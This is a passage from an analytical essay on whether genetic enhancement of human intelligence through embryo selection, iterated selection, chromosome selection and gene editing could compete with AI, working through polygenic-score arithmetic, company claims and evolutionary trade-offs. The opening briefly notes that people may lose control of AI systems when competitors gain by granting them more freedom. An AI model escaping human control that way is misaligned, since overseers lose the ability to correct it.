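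*AI is not normal technology* objects that a slow start does not show that AI will go on to behave like earlier technologies. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* adds that when machines replaced muscle power, people moved to work that needed brains, and it is not clear where they would go if machines replaced those too. Adoption may also be much faster in AI research, where it matters most, because an AI company can use a new model in its own research on the day it finishes training it, without waiting for other organizations to adopt it. People may also lose control of their AI systems if competitors gain by giving such systems more freedom. Carlsmith expects strong incentives to use powerful systems even when their makers cannot fully rely on them.

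The need for experiments could also slow progress. In his MIRI reply, Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times faster, but who have only ordinary computers and cannot do new experiments in physics or biology. He guesses that progress might be 50 times faster. If the researchers kept working in the same way, that would mean only about 2% of their work had to wait for something other than their own thinking. If a fifth of it had to wait, they would be just under five times faster. Yudkowsky expects them to adapt by choosing smaller experiments, which seems reasonable for software, but biologists cannot always avoid waiting for cells to grow.

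The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues against I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. One of his main reasons is diminishing returns, meaning that good ideas tend to get harder to find. Suppose the first improvement to an AI takes a year, and each improvement makes the AI 10% better at finding the next. If each is also 5% harder to find than the last, each takes less time, and in theory the AI makes infinitely many improvements in 22 years, though physical limits would stop it long before that. If each is 20% harder to find, the tenth improvement takes about two years and the fiftieth about 71.

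Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth. Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, agrees that the central question is how much further improvement each gain in intelligence makes possible. He infers from the growth of brains over the last few million years that our ancestors got increasing returns from larger ones. That is evidence about how evolution built brains up to human size, but weak evidence about what would happen when engineers try to go beyond it. Genewein and colleagues call sustained acceleration a strong assumption. They expect progress to flatten out eventually but don't know when this would happen in AI research.

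Diminishing returns would not remove the machines' lead, because much of it does not depend on self-improvement. The company's copies of the program would still work far more hours than the woman even if nobody ever improved it again. She is less able to benefit from a feedback loop, because any abler children she helped to create would have to grow up before they could help with the next step. Enhancement also has to spread one family at a time. Diminishing returns would make her more valuable only if discoveries came to depend more on rare ideas than on hours of work.

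Genewein and colleagues expect that if machines make most thinking cheap, the tasks that still require humans will become bottlenecks for the rest of the economy. Someone unusually good at those tasks would then be worth far more than she is now, but companies would also have a much stronger reason to automate them.

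## How much embryo selection and gene editing can deliver

Parents can already buy a weak version of what Hsu and Benson-Tilsen have in mind. A few American companies score the embryos from an IVF cycle, and the parents choose which one to implant. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Orchid predicts only health risks, while Herasight also predicts height, longevity and IQ, and Nucleus Genomics adds traits such as eye colour. With five embryos to choose from, the likely gain is about 5 IQ points. Getting near 7 SD would require methods that have so far worked only in mice or have not yet worked.

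### How a polygenic score works

A polygenic score starts with a genome-wide association study. Researchers collect DNA and test results from several hundred thousand people, go through millions of places where people's DNA differs, and check at each one whether people with one version do slightly better than people with the other. The differences are tiny, usually well under half an IQ point. The score then adds them up:

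*S* = *β*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *β*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + … + *β*<sub>m</sub>*x*<sub>m</sub>

Here *x* is the number of copies of a variant a person carries (0, 1 or 2), and *β* is the estimated effect of each copy. Someone with two copies of a variant worth 0.2 points and one copy of a variant worth −0.3 points gets 0.1 points from those two variants. Nucleus's model does this for about 7 million variants.

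Most of those variants have no effect themselves, but each lies close to one that does. People inherit DNA in long stretches, so they usually inherit the two together, which makes the first a marker for the second.

Polygenic scores tend to be less accurate for comparing siblings than for comparing strangers. If educated parents carry certain variants more often and also read to their children more, the variants' estimated effects will include some of the effect of the reading. Kong and colleagues (2018) showed this in Iceland by looking at the variants that parents had *not* passed on. Those variants could affect the children only through how the parents lived, yet they predicted the children's education about 30% as well as the variants the children had inherited. Scores can also pick up differences between regions or social groups that happen to differ in ancestry. These family and group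 differences don't help to choose an embryo, since all the embryos would have the same parents and home.

Siblings provide a good test of polygenic scores because chance decides which of their parents' variants each one gets. King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict* describes a study that used twins aged 7 to 26 to separate prediction within families from prediction between them. Scores for intelligence can lose fairly little predictive power within families. Aporia's *A new polygenic score for intelligence* reports that Herasight's score had a standardised effect of about 0.40 between families and 0.36 within them. Aporia is a partisan magazine, but it took these figures from Herasight's own paper.

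Scores are also less accurate outside the population the researchers studied, which is usually European. Variants that are inherited together in one population may not be in another, so the markers can stop predicting the trait. Martin and colleagues (2019) found that scores for a range of traits were on average less than a quarter as accurate in people of African ancestry as in Europeans. Herasight says its intelligence score keeps 66% of its effect in African Americans. An African American couple would therefore expect about two thirds of the gain a European couple would. The figure might be lower for people in Africa, since most African Americans have some European ancestors.

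### Choosing one embryo

The expected gain from choosing the highest-scoring embryo is

gain = *e*<sub>n</sub> × *σ*

where *σ* is the SD of the score among siblings, in IQ points, and *e*<sub>n</sub> is the average value of the highest of *n* random draws from a bell curve, in SDs. For two embryos *e*<sub>n</sub> is 0.56, for five it is 1.16, and for ten it is 1.54.

Nucleus launched a new set of models called Vitruvian in September 2026. Nucleus's founder, Kian Sadeghi, wrote that the intelligence model could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". The score explains about 19% of the variance in ability between siblings, according to the company's technical paper as described in a news report reposted on the site Freedom Bunker.

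If siblings' IQs correlate at 0.5, half of the variance lies within families, and siblings vary around their family's average with an SD of 15 × √0.5 = 10.6 points. The score explains 19% of that within-family variance, so its SD is 10.6 × √0.19 = 4.6 points. The highest-scoring of five embryos should be 1.16 SDs above the average embryo, which is 1.16 × 4.6, or about 5 points. For the highest-scoring of ten, the gain should be about 7 points.

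The 14 points are the gap between the best and the worst of ten embryos. The worst is as far below the average as the best is above it, so the gap is twice the gain from choosing the best embryo over an average one. Nucleus's own paper gives the gap as 14.3 points for ten embryos and 10.8 for five, and the gain as half that. A couple without the test would on average get an average embryo, so the test would add 7 points at most.

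Even that estimate assumes the best embryo becomes a child. Many embryos fail to implant or miscarry. If each of five has a 50% chance of leading to a birth, and the parents try them in order from highest-ranked to lowest until one succeeds, the expected gain drops from about 5 points to 3. It drops further if they want two children from the same batch.

The 19% is an adjusted estimate. Nucleus tested its score on about 40,000 siblings in UK Biobank, whose reasoning test has only 13 questions. When people take the test twice, their results correlate at only about 0.6, so luck accounts for much of any one result. Nucleus corrected for this, which is reasonable because parents care about their child's ability, not luck. Even with the correction, though, the test covers only verbal and numerical reasoning, so it isn't a full test of intelligence. Without the correction, the 19% would be about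 12%, if Nucleus assumed a similar reliability, and the best of five would gain about 4 points. The companies' critics are right that the adjustment makes the score look better, but it changes the parents' expected gain by only about a point.

### How the claims compare

In a 2019 paper in *Cell*, Karavani and colleagues simulated the embryos that couples might have by combining real people's genomes. They estimated that selection would add about 2.5 IQ points with five embryos and 3 with ten. They also studied 28 large families with grown children, and the child with the highest genetic score for height was the tallest in only 7 of them.

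Their result is consistent with Nucleus's. Scores in 2019 explained about 5% of the variance in IQ, so the formula gives a gain of 2.8 points for five embryos, close to what they found. The gain grows with the square root of the variance explained, so a score that explains almost four times as much variance should roughly double the gain.

Shulman and Bostrom used the same formula in 2014 but assumed a much better score than anyone had, with an SD of 7.5 points among siblings. Choosing the best of 2 embryos would then add 4.2 points, the best of 10 11.5 points, the best of 100 18.8 points, and the best of 1,000 24.3 points.

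Herasight has published more of its evidence than Nucleus has. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) tested its score on 4,642 pairs of siblings from UK Biobank and on a second group of siblings. After a correction for the shortness of the test, the score's correlation with ability within families was about 0.45, which means it explained about 20% of the variance, according to the abstract reprinted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. Outsiders cannot rebuild the score because the company has kept its algorithm secret, but the paper says the main findings also held for a score made from public data.

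| Estimate | Share of sibling variance explained | Best of 5 over average | Best of 10 over average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karavani and colleagues (simulation, 2019) | about 5% | 2.5 | 3 |
| Nucleus (2026) | 19% | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Herasight (2026, gains worked out from the formula) | 20% | 5.5 | 7.3 |
| Shulman and Bostrom (assumed future score, 2014) | 50% | 8.7 | 11.5 |

In 2025, Herasight advertised a gain of 6 to 9 IQ points, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*. If the correlation between the genetic predictor and IQ is 0.45, a gain of 6 points requires choosing from about six embryos, and a gain of 9 requires about twenty, far more than most couples get from an IVF cycle.

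The two companies built their scores separately, and the scores now explain nearly the same amount of variance. This makes it less likely that one company exaggerated to match the other, but both relied heavily on UK Biobank, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation. Common variants also leave limited room for improvement. Nucleus says its score captures about 62% of the genetic variance that common variants cause. If that is right, a perfect score based on common variants would raise the gain from the best of ten embryos from 7 points to 9. Going beyond that would require studying rare variants, which takes much larger samples.

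### The watchdog and the doctors

On 11 September 2026, a week before the Vitruvian launch, the National Advertising Division (NAD), the American ad industry's self-regulator, recommended that Nucleus change or drop several claims. The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) lists disease risk, height, IQ and eye colour among the predictions whose accuracy Nucleus had overstated. Freedom Bunker reports that the NAD held Nucleus had not shown that its test could pick out the embryo with the highest IQ from several. MeteoWeb's *Selezione genetica degli embrioni per quoziente intellettivo* (2026) explains the NAD's reasoning that an average benefit across thousands of people doesn't show that the test can rank four or five real embryos.

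The formula supports both sides, because they make different claims. If the score explains 19% of sibling variance and the parents have two embryos, the higher-scoring one would become the more intelligent child about 64% of the time. With five embryos, the top-scoring one would be the most intelligent slightly under 40% of the time, compared with 20% for a random choice. About three in ten children chosen this way would still end up below their family's expected average. The NAD said Nucleus's ads implied that the test can tell a couple which embryo will be the smartest, and it can't do that. But choosing by score can still add 5 points on average.

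Nucleus said that the NAD's "conclusions cannot be reconciled" and that it would appeal. Sadeghi makes a more modest claim in interviews than the company does in its subway ads. In CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*, he acknowledged that the company sells predictions, not guarantees, and argued that parents should have as much genetic information as possible. He also compared choosing an embryo to preferring a partner who is tall or went to a famous university.

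The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM), the main professional body for US fertility doctors, went further than the NAD. In December 2025, its ethics and practice committees called polygenic embryo screening "a nascent and unproven technology" that clinics should not yet use. According to MeteoWeb, the society would allow it only in research supervised by an ethics committee. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that the ASRM considers choosing traits such as intelligence and height outside the scope of reproductive medicine.

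The ASRM's strongest point is that these gains all come from models, and nobody has followed a group of selected children to test them. Such a test would take a long time. According to City News Service's *Super babies?*, only a few hundred children had been born after polygenic screening by 2025, and the oldest were just over 5. Detecting a difference of 5 IQ points between two groups takes about 140 children in each. Researchers would also need a fair comparison group, since the parents are mostly rich technology executives and investors.

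Herasight replies to this kind of criticism that sibling studies are the next best evidence. *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening*, which is about the company's disease scores, calls the technology ready for use and says that customers can't judge firms that don't validate their scores within families. I think the sibling evidence deserves more weight than the doctors give it, but calling the technology ready is a judgement about safety and fairness as well as accuracy.

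The geneticist Sasha Gusev attacked an earlier Nucleus product in The Infinitesimal's *Genomic prediction of IQ is modern snake oil*, calling such prediction inaccurate and confounded. The sibling tests largely address the confounding, since siblings share their parents and upbringing. They do less to address the inaccuracy, because the score explains only 19% of the variance.

### More embryos and more rounds

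In vitro gametogenesis (IVG), making eggs or sperm from ordinary body cells, would remove the limit on the number of embryos. With Nucleus's score, the best of 100 embryos would gain about 12 points and the best of 1,000 about 15. Going from ten embryos to a thousand only doubles the gain, because higher scores quickly become rarer.

Iterated selection gets around this by crossing the selected embryos in the laboratory and choosing again among the new ones. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that five rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos might add up to 65 IQ points, and ten rounds up to 130. Those estimates assume a better polygenic score than Nucleus's. With Nucleus's score, five rounds would add at most about 35 points, and a gain of 7 SD would take about fifteen rounds.

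Repeated rounds also reduce each parent's genetic share in the child. Crossing embryos from the same couple is inbreeding, which brings out harmful recessive variants, so each round needs new families. After five rounds without any shared ancestors, the child would descend from 32 people and get about 3% of its DNA from each, which few couples going through IVF want.

Biologists can do the central step in mice. In 2023, Katsuhiko Hayashi's group in Japan made eggs from the cells of male mice, and seven pups were born from 630 embryos. The work is harder with human cells. Murase and colleagues (2024) got the early precursors of human eggs and sperm to reset many of the chemical marks on their DNA, but the cells did not mature. Resetting these marks is part of the problem that Benson-Tilsen considers the main obstacle. In 2025, a team in Oregon instead put the nuclei of skin cells into donated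 eggs and induced the eggs to discard half of their chromosomes. The eggs discarded them more or less at random, so the resulting embryos were abnormal. City News Service mentions Conception, an Altman-backed company that is trying to turn blood cells into eggs and is still doing basic research.

### Choosing chromosomes

Embryo selection leaves out many of the parents' good variants, because even the best embryo carries many of their worse chromosomes. Each parent has two copies of each of 23 chromosomes, and a child gets a mixture of the two. Chromosome selection would let a laboratory pick the better copy of each one.

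By the same arithmetic, picking the better of two versions of each of 46 chromosomes could add about 25 points. If Nucleus's score also explains 19% of the variance in the whole population, its SD there is 15 × √0.19 = 6.5 points. If the chromosomes were equal in size, each would have an SD of 6.5/√46, or just under 1 point. Picking the better of two gains 0.56 SD, so each choice adds about 0.54 points, and 46 choices add 25. Real chromosomes differ in size, which lowers the total slightly. A couple would need more than 15 million embryos to get the same result by ordinary embryo selection.

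Using two people in place of each parent would let the laboratory choose from four copies of each chromosome, raising the gain to about 46 points. Benson-Tilsen likes the method because it doesn't require generations of embryos. Biologists have known how to move single chromosomes between cultured cells since the 1970s, but the transfer rarely works and often damages the chromosome. Nobody has assembled a human genome this way. An assembled genome would also need the right chemical marks, which differ between egg and sperm chromosomes.

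### Ten SDs and fifty points

Benson-Tilsen estimated that aggressive selection with the scores of 2024 would add about 50 IQ points. He got there by assuming that a laboratory could push the *score* up by 10 SD, which is not the same as raising intelligence by 10 SD. To convert one into the other, multiply by the correlation *r* between the score and IQ:

gain = 10 × 15 × *r*

A gain of 50 points implies that *r* is 0.33, meaning the score explains 11% of the variance, which was a fair assumption for 2024. If the score explained 19%, as Nucleus claims its score does, *r* would be 0.44 and the same selection would add 65 points. With a 2019 score, it would have added about 34.

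The arithmetic of his conversion is therefore sound, and if anything his figure is now too low. Raising the average by the full 105 points would take 16 SD of selection on Nucleus's score. But his target is many people at 7 SD, which doesn't require the average child to reach that level. If selection raised the average by 65 points, the children would still vary with an SD of about 13.5 points because of everything the score misses. About 1 in 650 would then be above 7 SD, or about 150 in a programme of 100,000 children. If the average gain were only 50 points, about 1 in 20,000 would be, so even a modest improvement in the score could greatly increase the number of children above 7 SD.

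All of these projections assume that a linear relationship holds far outside the range of the people in whom researchers measured it. Even if a laboratory could produce a child whose score was 10 SD above average, the relationship might not hold that far out, and the child might not be healthy.

### Editing embryos

Embryo selection can only use variants the parents carry, while heritable editing could add new ones. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, Visscher and colleagues modelled the effects of editing embryos at several places in the genome at once to prevent common diseases. They found that about ten well-chosen edits could cut the lifetime risk of coronary artery disease or type 2 diabetes more than tenfold. They did not address intelligence, and they assumed that the edits were safe, that biologists knew which variants to change, and that the effects added up.

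Shai Carmi, Henry Greely and Kevin Mitchell replied in the same journal that the results depended mostly on these assumptions. They called embryo editing unsafe and unproven, and noted that researchers know the causal variants for only a small part of the genetic risk. A variant that protects against one disease may also raise the risk of another.

Finding causal variants matters much more for editing than for selection. Suppose ten neighbouring variants always occur together in the people studied, and those who have them score slightly higher on intelligence tests. Researchers can't tell from this which of the ten is responsible. Parents who choose an embryo with that stretch of DNA get all ten, so they don't need to know. An editor who changes only one has a 1 in 10 chance of picking the right one. Researchers can narrow the list by studying populations in which the variants occur separately,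 or by testing what each does in cells, but so far they have done this for few of the variants linked to intelligence.

Intelligence is also a harder target than the diseases in the model. Some single variants have large effects on cholesterol or Alzheimer's risk, but none of the common variants known to affect intelligence do. If each correct edit added 0.3 IQ points, as in the example Hsu cited, a gain of 105 points would take 350 correct edits, or 700 edits in total if only half hit the causal variant.

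Present methods cannot make that many changes safely. If each edit had a 1% chance of causing serious damage, 97% of embryos with 350 edits would have at least one such error. When Zuccaro and colleagues (2020) cut just one gene in human embryos with CRISPR, the standard editing tool, some cells lost the whole chromosome. Newer editors avoid much of this damage by changing single letters without cutting through the DNA.

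Laboratories could also edit cells in a dish, read their DNA, and discard the faulty ones before making an embryo. The American company eGenesis did this with pigs, to make kidneys suitable for human patients, and cloned the edited cells to produce living animals with 69 edits. Most of those edits disabled copies of the same viral sequence, so one molecular guide could find them all, whereas editing 350 different variants would need hundreds of guides. Doing this in humans would first require solving the problem of the chemical marks, so large-scale editing depends on much of the same biology as iterated selection.

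### Editing adults

Editing people who are already alive would avoid the problem of eggs and sperm and the wait for a child to grow up. Benson-Tilsen puts the limit of this approach at 2 or 3 SD because many of the genes have already had their effect and many cells would not be edited. One successful edit to a single-cell embryo reaches the whole body, whereas an adult has about 86 billion neurons that would each need to be edited.

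The losses multiply. Suppose half of the variants' effect still depends on what the genes do in adulthood, the editor reaches 30% of the relevant cells, and half of the intended edits work in each cell it reaches. An adult would then get 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 7.5% of the benefit an embryo would get, so edits worth 105 points in an embryo would add about 8 in an adult. The three fractions are guesses, and the brain might not respond in proportion when only some of its cells change. But all three would have to be close to 1 for an adult to gain nearly as much as an embryo.

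Methods for delivering gene editors into the body are improving. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby called KJ Muldoon, who had a rare and often fatal liver disease, with an editor designed for his mutation. They packed it into fatty particles, which the liver absorbs readily, but a barrier keeps most such particles out of the brain. In the same year, Sousa and colleagues injected an editor into the brains of newborn mice with a severe neurological disease and corrected up to about half of the faulty copies of the gene in the cortex. Each treatment corrected one harmful mutation with a large effect. Raising a healthy adult's intelligence would require hundreds of different edits with tiny effects. These might have to be spread over several doses, and the immune system may attack the editor or its carrier after the first dose.

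## Whether an optimised human would be more capable or less

Even if laboratories solved all these problems, a child with a very high polygenic score might turn out less able than the score predicted. People who expect this usually start from Algernon's law, the objection that evolution would already have made any simple change that improved brains.

### Algernon's law

*Algernon's Law*, an essay Yudkowsky (1996) wrote as a teenager, states the objection as a rule: "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." He wanted to create specialists by stimulating chosen parts of the brain, and he expected them to get better at one thing and worse at others, because neurons would be diverted from other abilities. He thought this could be worthwhile if the specialists were happy and could solve problems nobody else could. He also thought people could get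 around the law, but not by accident.

The words "simple" and "major" matter a great deal, because a single mutation with a large effect is much more likely to spread than one with a small effect. Suppose that among early humans, every 15 IQ points meant 10% more surviving children, and that the population had 10,000 breeding adults. A new mutation that gives its carriers a fraction *s* more surviving children has roughly a 2*s* chance of escaping early extinction, and then takes about (2/*s*) ln(2*N*) generations to spread through a population of *N* breeding adults. A mutation worth 15 points would have had nearly a 1 in 5 chance of surviving, and would have needed about 200 generations, or 5,500 years, to spread. A mutation worth 0.3 points would have died out 249 times in 250. If it survived, it would have needed about 10,000 generations, or 280,000 years, which is nearly as long as *Homo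 sapiens* has existed.

So the law gives us good reason to distrust any single change that is supposed to bring a large gain, but much less reason to distrust a genome that combines thousands of variants worth a fraction of a point each, because natural selection has had little time to favour or remove those variants.

Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, turned the law into a test for any proposed enhancement. They ask why people have not already evolved to have it, and they accept three kinds of answer. Conditions may have changed, so that a trait with too many drawbacks for hunter-gatherers is worth having now. People may want something other than what natural selection favours, as when they use contraception. Evolution may also have been unable to produce the change.

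Bostrom and Sandberg give losing the appendix as an example of a change that natural selection could not reach. People would probably have survived better without an appendix, but natural selection works through small steps, and each step would have made things worse because a smaller appendix gets infected more easily. A surgeon can remove the appendix in one operation.

The test is strict because it requires a specific answer. If someone proposes to raise mathematical ability and can't think how this would have left people with fewer descendants, Bostrom and Sandberg take that as a warning that the change has an important effect nobody has understood. For this reason, they are wary of drugs that reduce the need for sleep. Sleep saves energy, which matters less now, but it also does other things that scientists understand poorly.

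### What a larger brain would cost

The drawbacks of a larger brain that biologists understand best are its energy use and the difficulty it adds to childbirth. The brain makes up 2% of an adult's weight but uses 20% of the body's energy, and in newborns it uses 60%. Brain size is also somewhat correlated with ability. Bostrom and Sandberg gave a correlation of 0.33 with test scores, and *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) raised that figure to 0.4, though some of the largest studies find about 0.2.

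If we take 0.3 as a compromise for the correlation between brain size and intelligence, and the relationship held that far, people at 7 SD would on average have brains 2.1 SD larger than normal. One SD of brain size is roughly 10%, so their brains would be about a fifth larger and use about 24 watts instead of 20. The extra energy is under 90 kilocalories a day, less than a banana provides. A newborn would need about 13% more food, and its head would be about 2 centimetres larger in circumference, which modern hospitals could manage by doing more caesareans.

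Wiring would not rule out a brain of this size either. Zhang and Sejnowski (2000) compared 59 mammal species and found that the volume of white matter, the brain's long-distance cabling, grows faster than that of grey matter, roughly as grey matter volume to the power of 1.23. A brain with a fifth more grey matter would need about a quarter more cabling, and signals would have 6 or 7% further to travel. Wiring becomes a serious problem only in much larger brains.

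These known costs are low, but brain size accounts for less than a tenth of the differences in people's scores. Most of a 7 SD gain would have to come from changes whose costs are unknown. Animal experiments suggest what these costs could be. Kotrschal and colleagues (2013) bred guppies for larger or smaller brains. After two generations, the two groups differed in brain size by about 9%, and the large-brained females did better at a simple counting task. But the large-brained fish had smaller guts and about 19% fewer young in their first brood. Mery and Kawecki (2003) bred fruit flies that learned faster, and found that their larvae competed less well when food was short.

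Both experiments support Algernon's law, because the animals got better at learning but worse at surviving or reproducing. The flies' disadvantage appeared when food was scarce, which fits the idea that conditions have changed. The guppies' smaller broods are harder to explain that way, though a parent who wants one able child may not mind lower fertility.

### Better memory and attention

In "Why Aren't We Smarter Already" (2011), the psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig argue that having more of a mental ability is often worse, for two reasons. For many tasks there is an ideal level of an ability, and exceeding it lowers performance. Improving one ability may also harm another. Scientific American discusses the paper in *Are we as smart or dumb as we can get*.

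Attention is their main example of the first. Imagine someone who has to name as many animals as possible. She starts with farm animals, gets slower as she runs out, and eventually needs to switch to fish, which takes a few seconds. In an illustration Hills and Hertwig use, a topic yields 1 − e<sup>−0.6*t*</sup> of its total value after *t* seconds, and switching takes 5 seconds. Her average rate is then

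(1 − e<sup>−0.6*t*</sup>) / (*t* + 5)

which is highest if she switches after about 3 seconds. If a drug kept her on each topic for 10 seconds, she would do about 36% worse. This may be why stimulants tend to help people who score low to begin with and do little for high scorers, or even make them worse. In one trial they cite, modafinil improved performance only in the volunteers with lower IQs.

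Hills and Hertwig cite Solomon Shereshevskii, a Russian whose memory seemed to have no limits, as an example of how one exceptional ability can harm others. He complained that he could not recognise faces because he remembered every change of expression. In a more controlled case, Tang and colleagues gave mice extra copies of a gene for a receptor involved in learning in 1999, and the mice remembered better. Two years later, Wei and colleagues found that the same kind of mice were more sensitive to long-lasting pain.

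This is good evidence about drugs and single genes, which greatly change one part of the brain while leaving the rest alone. It is less convincing about people who are more able in general. If a better memory usually meant worse reasoning, scores for the two would be negatively correlated, but the correlations behind g are positive. Whatever makes some people better at most tests can apparently improve one ability without weakening another, at least within the range psychologists have observed.

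Hills and Hertwig also use a more contentious example, a 2006 hypothesis by Gregory Cochran, Jason Hardy and Henry Harpending. It holds that some inherited diseases are more common among Ashkenazi Jews because carrying one copy of the variant raises intelligence. Bostrom and Sandberg call the evidence circumstantial and say that confirming the hypothesis would require finding higher IQs in carriers. Some geneticists have argued that chance can explain why the diseases are more common, since the population descends from a small number of founders.

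### Autism, schizophrenia and other traits

Geneticists can look for side effects directly, by checking whether the genetic variants associated with higher test scores are also associated with other traits. A genetic correlation measures this overlap on a scale from −1 to 1. Savage and colleagues (2018) studied intelligence in about 270,000 people and found that most of the overlaps were favourable. The genetic correlation was about −0.4 with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, −0.3 with symptoms of depression, −0.3 with Alzheimer's disease, −0.2 with schizophrenia, and +0.4 with a long life. The main exception was autism, at about +0.2.

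A correlation of 0.2 means very little for embryo selection but could matter at 7 SD. To see this, treat the tendency towards autism as a bell curve and suppose that the 2% of children furthest along it are autistic. The average then moves by

shift = *r*<sub>g</sub> × √(*h*²<sub>autism</sub> / *h*²<sub>IQ</sub>) × gain

where *r*<sub>g</sub> is the genetic correlation, *h*² is heritability, and the shift and gain are in SDs. Common variants account for about 12% of the variance in the tendency towards autism and, going by Nucleus's figures, about 30% for intelligence. A gain of 5 IQ points would raise the share of autistic children from 2% to 2.2%. A gain of 7 SD would raise it to about 12%.

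If we use the higher heritabilities from family studies, 80% for autism and 50% for intelligence, the formula predicts that a 7 SD increase would make nearly 40% of the children autistic. It also predicts that schizophrenia would almost disappear. Both projections extend a linear relationship far beyond the data, so they are useful for little more than identifying which risks to watch.

Because the overlap is small, a laboratory could also avoid most of the increase in autism by choosing variants that raise intelligence without affecting autism. With perfect knowledge of the variants, this would reduce the gain in intelligence by only 1 − √(1 − 0.2²), or about 2%. Present scores for autism are too poor for this to work reliably.

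The side effects depend on what the laboratory selects for. Data on years of education are easier to collect than test results, so researchers have often used them as a stand-in for ability. Demange and colleagues (2021) separated the genetics of education into a part shared with test performance and a part that was not. The second part, which presumably includes traits such as persistence, was associated with a higher risk of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. Choosing embryos by a score for education would therefore carry different risks from choosing them by a score for intelligence.

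### Ten thousand years of selection

Genetic variants linked to intelligence should have stopped becoming more common long ago if natural selection had already brought intelligence to its best level. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) compared DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Middle East over the past 18,000 years, looking for variants that kept becoming more or less common in a way that migration and chance could not explain. According to the abstract, reprinted in The Nature-Nurture-Nietzsche Newsletter's *Recent Human Evolution in Europe*, combinations of variants that predict complex traits today have shifted by about one standard deviation. Those that predict better cognitive performance became more common, and those that predict schizophrenia became rarer.

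That is a modest change. If the cognitive score had moved by a full standard deviation and predicted ability as well as Nucleus's score does, the shift would amount to about 6.5 IQ points over some 350 generations. Parents could gain about as much by choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos. The change would still count against the view that intelligence had reached its best level before farming began.

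Scientists disagree about how to interpret the result. Akbari and colleagues caution that they measured the variants' effects in industrial societies, and that it is unclear which traits helped people in the past. Technology Networks' *Natural Selection Shaped Modern Human Genomes More Than Previously Thought* gives household income as an example of a trait that makes no sense in prehistory. Natural selection might have acted against schizophrenia, or for resistance to some disease, and made the cognitive variants more common as a side effect.

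The method could also mislead. Selection explains only about 2% of the changes in frequency (Oliveau, *Natural selection is accelerating, massive DNA study finds*), so a small error in accounting for migration could look like selection. This has happened before. Several teams reported that natural selection had made northern Europeans taller, but in 2019 two groups found that most of the evidence vanished with better estimates of the variants' effects. In *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026) tested 7,244 people from five regions of the world and found 31 clear signals of selection, compared with 479 in the larger study.

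Some writers have used the cognitive result to make claims about race. *Race Realism vs. 15,836 Ancient Genomes* (2026) disputes these claims. Akbari and colleagues studied one part of the world over time, so their result can't rank populations, especially since polygenic scores work badly when applied across populations.

The finding is mildly encouraging for enhancement. It suggests that at least some useful variants were still spreading when recorded history began, so a variant that many people lack today isn't necessarily harmful.

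### What the chickens lost

The high-oil maize that Hsu cites as evidence of room for improvement yields far less grain than ordinary maize. Breeding raised the oil content of its kernels from under 5% to about 20%. The oil is in the germ, the part that grows into a new plant, so the strain has large germs and less room for starch.

Meat chickens are a closer comparison because selection changed the whole body. Zuidhof and colleagues (2014) raised birds from strains of 1957, 1978 and 2005 on the same feed. At eight weeks, they weighed about 0.9, 1.8 and 4.2 kilograms. If the standard deviation in weight among the 1957 birds was about 12% of their average, the 2005 birds were about 30 standard deviations heavier.

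Breeding chickens to grow fast has harmed them in several ways. Knowles and colleagues (2008) examined 51,000 chickens, about 40 days old, on British farms and found that over 27% walked badly and 3% could hardly walk at all. Fast-growing birds are also prone to heart failure. Farmers have to keep the parent birds hungry, because those that eat as much as they want get fat, lay fewer good eggs and often die early.

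Chicken breeders got the heavier birds they selected for, but legs, hearts and fertility got worse because for decades they selected for little besides weight. In a breeding company's study, Kapell and colleagues (2012) reported that leg disorders became less common over 25 years once the company's breeders also selected for sound legs, while the birds kept getting heavier. A laboratory that selected for intelligence could also select for health if it knew what to measure. But the chicken breeders could see which birds limped and had a new generation to examine every year, whereas a similar problem in children might take thirty years to appear.

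A gain of 7 SD would have brought the 1957 chicken to only about 1.7 kilograms, slightly less than the 1978 strain weighed. This suggests that a 7 SD change is not absurd for a living thing, though growers were already complaining about weak legs by the 1970s.

### Settings that overshoot

The amount of oil in a kernel is a single quantity that can simply increase, but better thinking probably depends on keeping many things in balance. For example, a child's brain grows far more connections than it needs and then removes the ones it doesn't use. If it removes them too slowly, it keeps connections it doesn't need, and if it removes them too fast, it loses some that it does.

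Suppose the 10,000 variants in Hsu's calculation act through 100 settings like this one, with 100 variants affecting each. Suppose also that each setting works best at 1 SD above today's average, and that performance falls with the square of the distance from that value. Most people would do better with a higher value. Researchers would therefore find that variants that raise a setting are associated with slightly higher intelligence, and they would combine these effects into a score.

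A genome 7 SD above average on this score would have each setting higher by 7/√100, or 0.7 SD, which moves it towards its best value without overshooting. The benefit shrinks as a setting gets closer to that value, so the person would gain about 4.5 SD rather than 7, which is still enormous.

If the same variants act through only 10 settings, each setting would have to move by 7/√10, or 2.2 SD, and would end up further from the best value than it started. The person would be about 11 IQ points less able than someone with average settings. Hsu's genome with every favourable variant, 100 SD above the mean, would be disastrous in either case.

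Nobody knows how many settings there are or how close people already are to the best values. Studies of living people can't tell us, because adding up the variants' effects explains the same share of the differences between people in both versions of the example. Repairing rare harmful mutations is more likely to work, because it is hard to overshoot when repairing a broken gene.

### The test and the ability

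Even if everything added up, the child would be outstanding at what the laboratory selected for, which is a test score. How much of the gain would carry over to the philosophical ability that Benson-Tilsen wants depends on the genetic correlation between the two:

gain in the ability = gain on the test × genetic correlation

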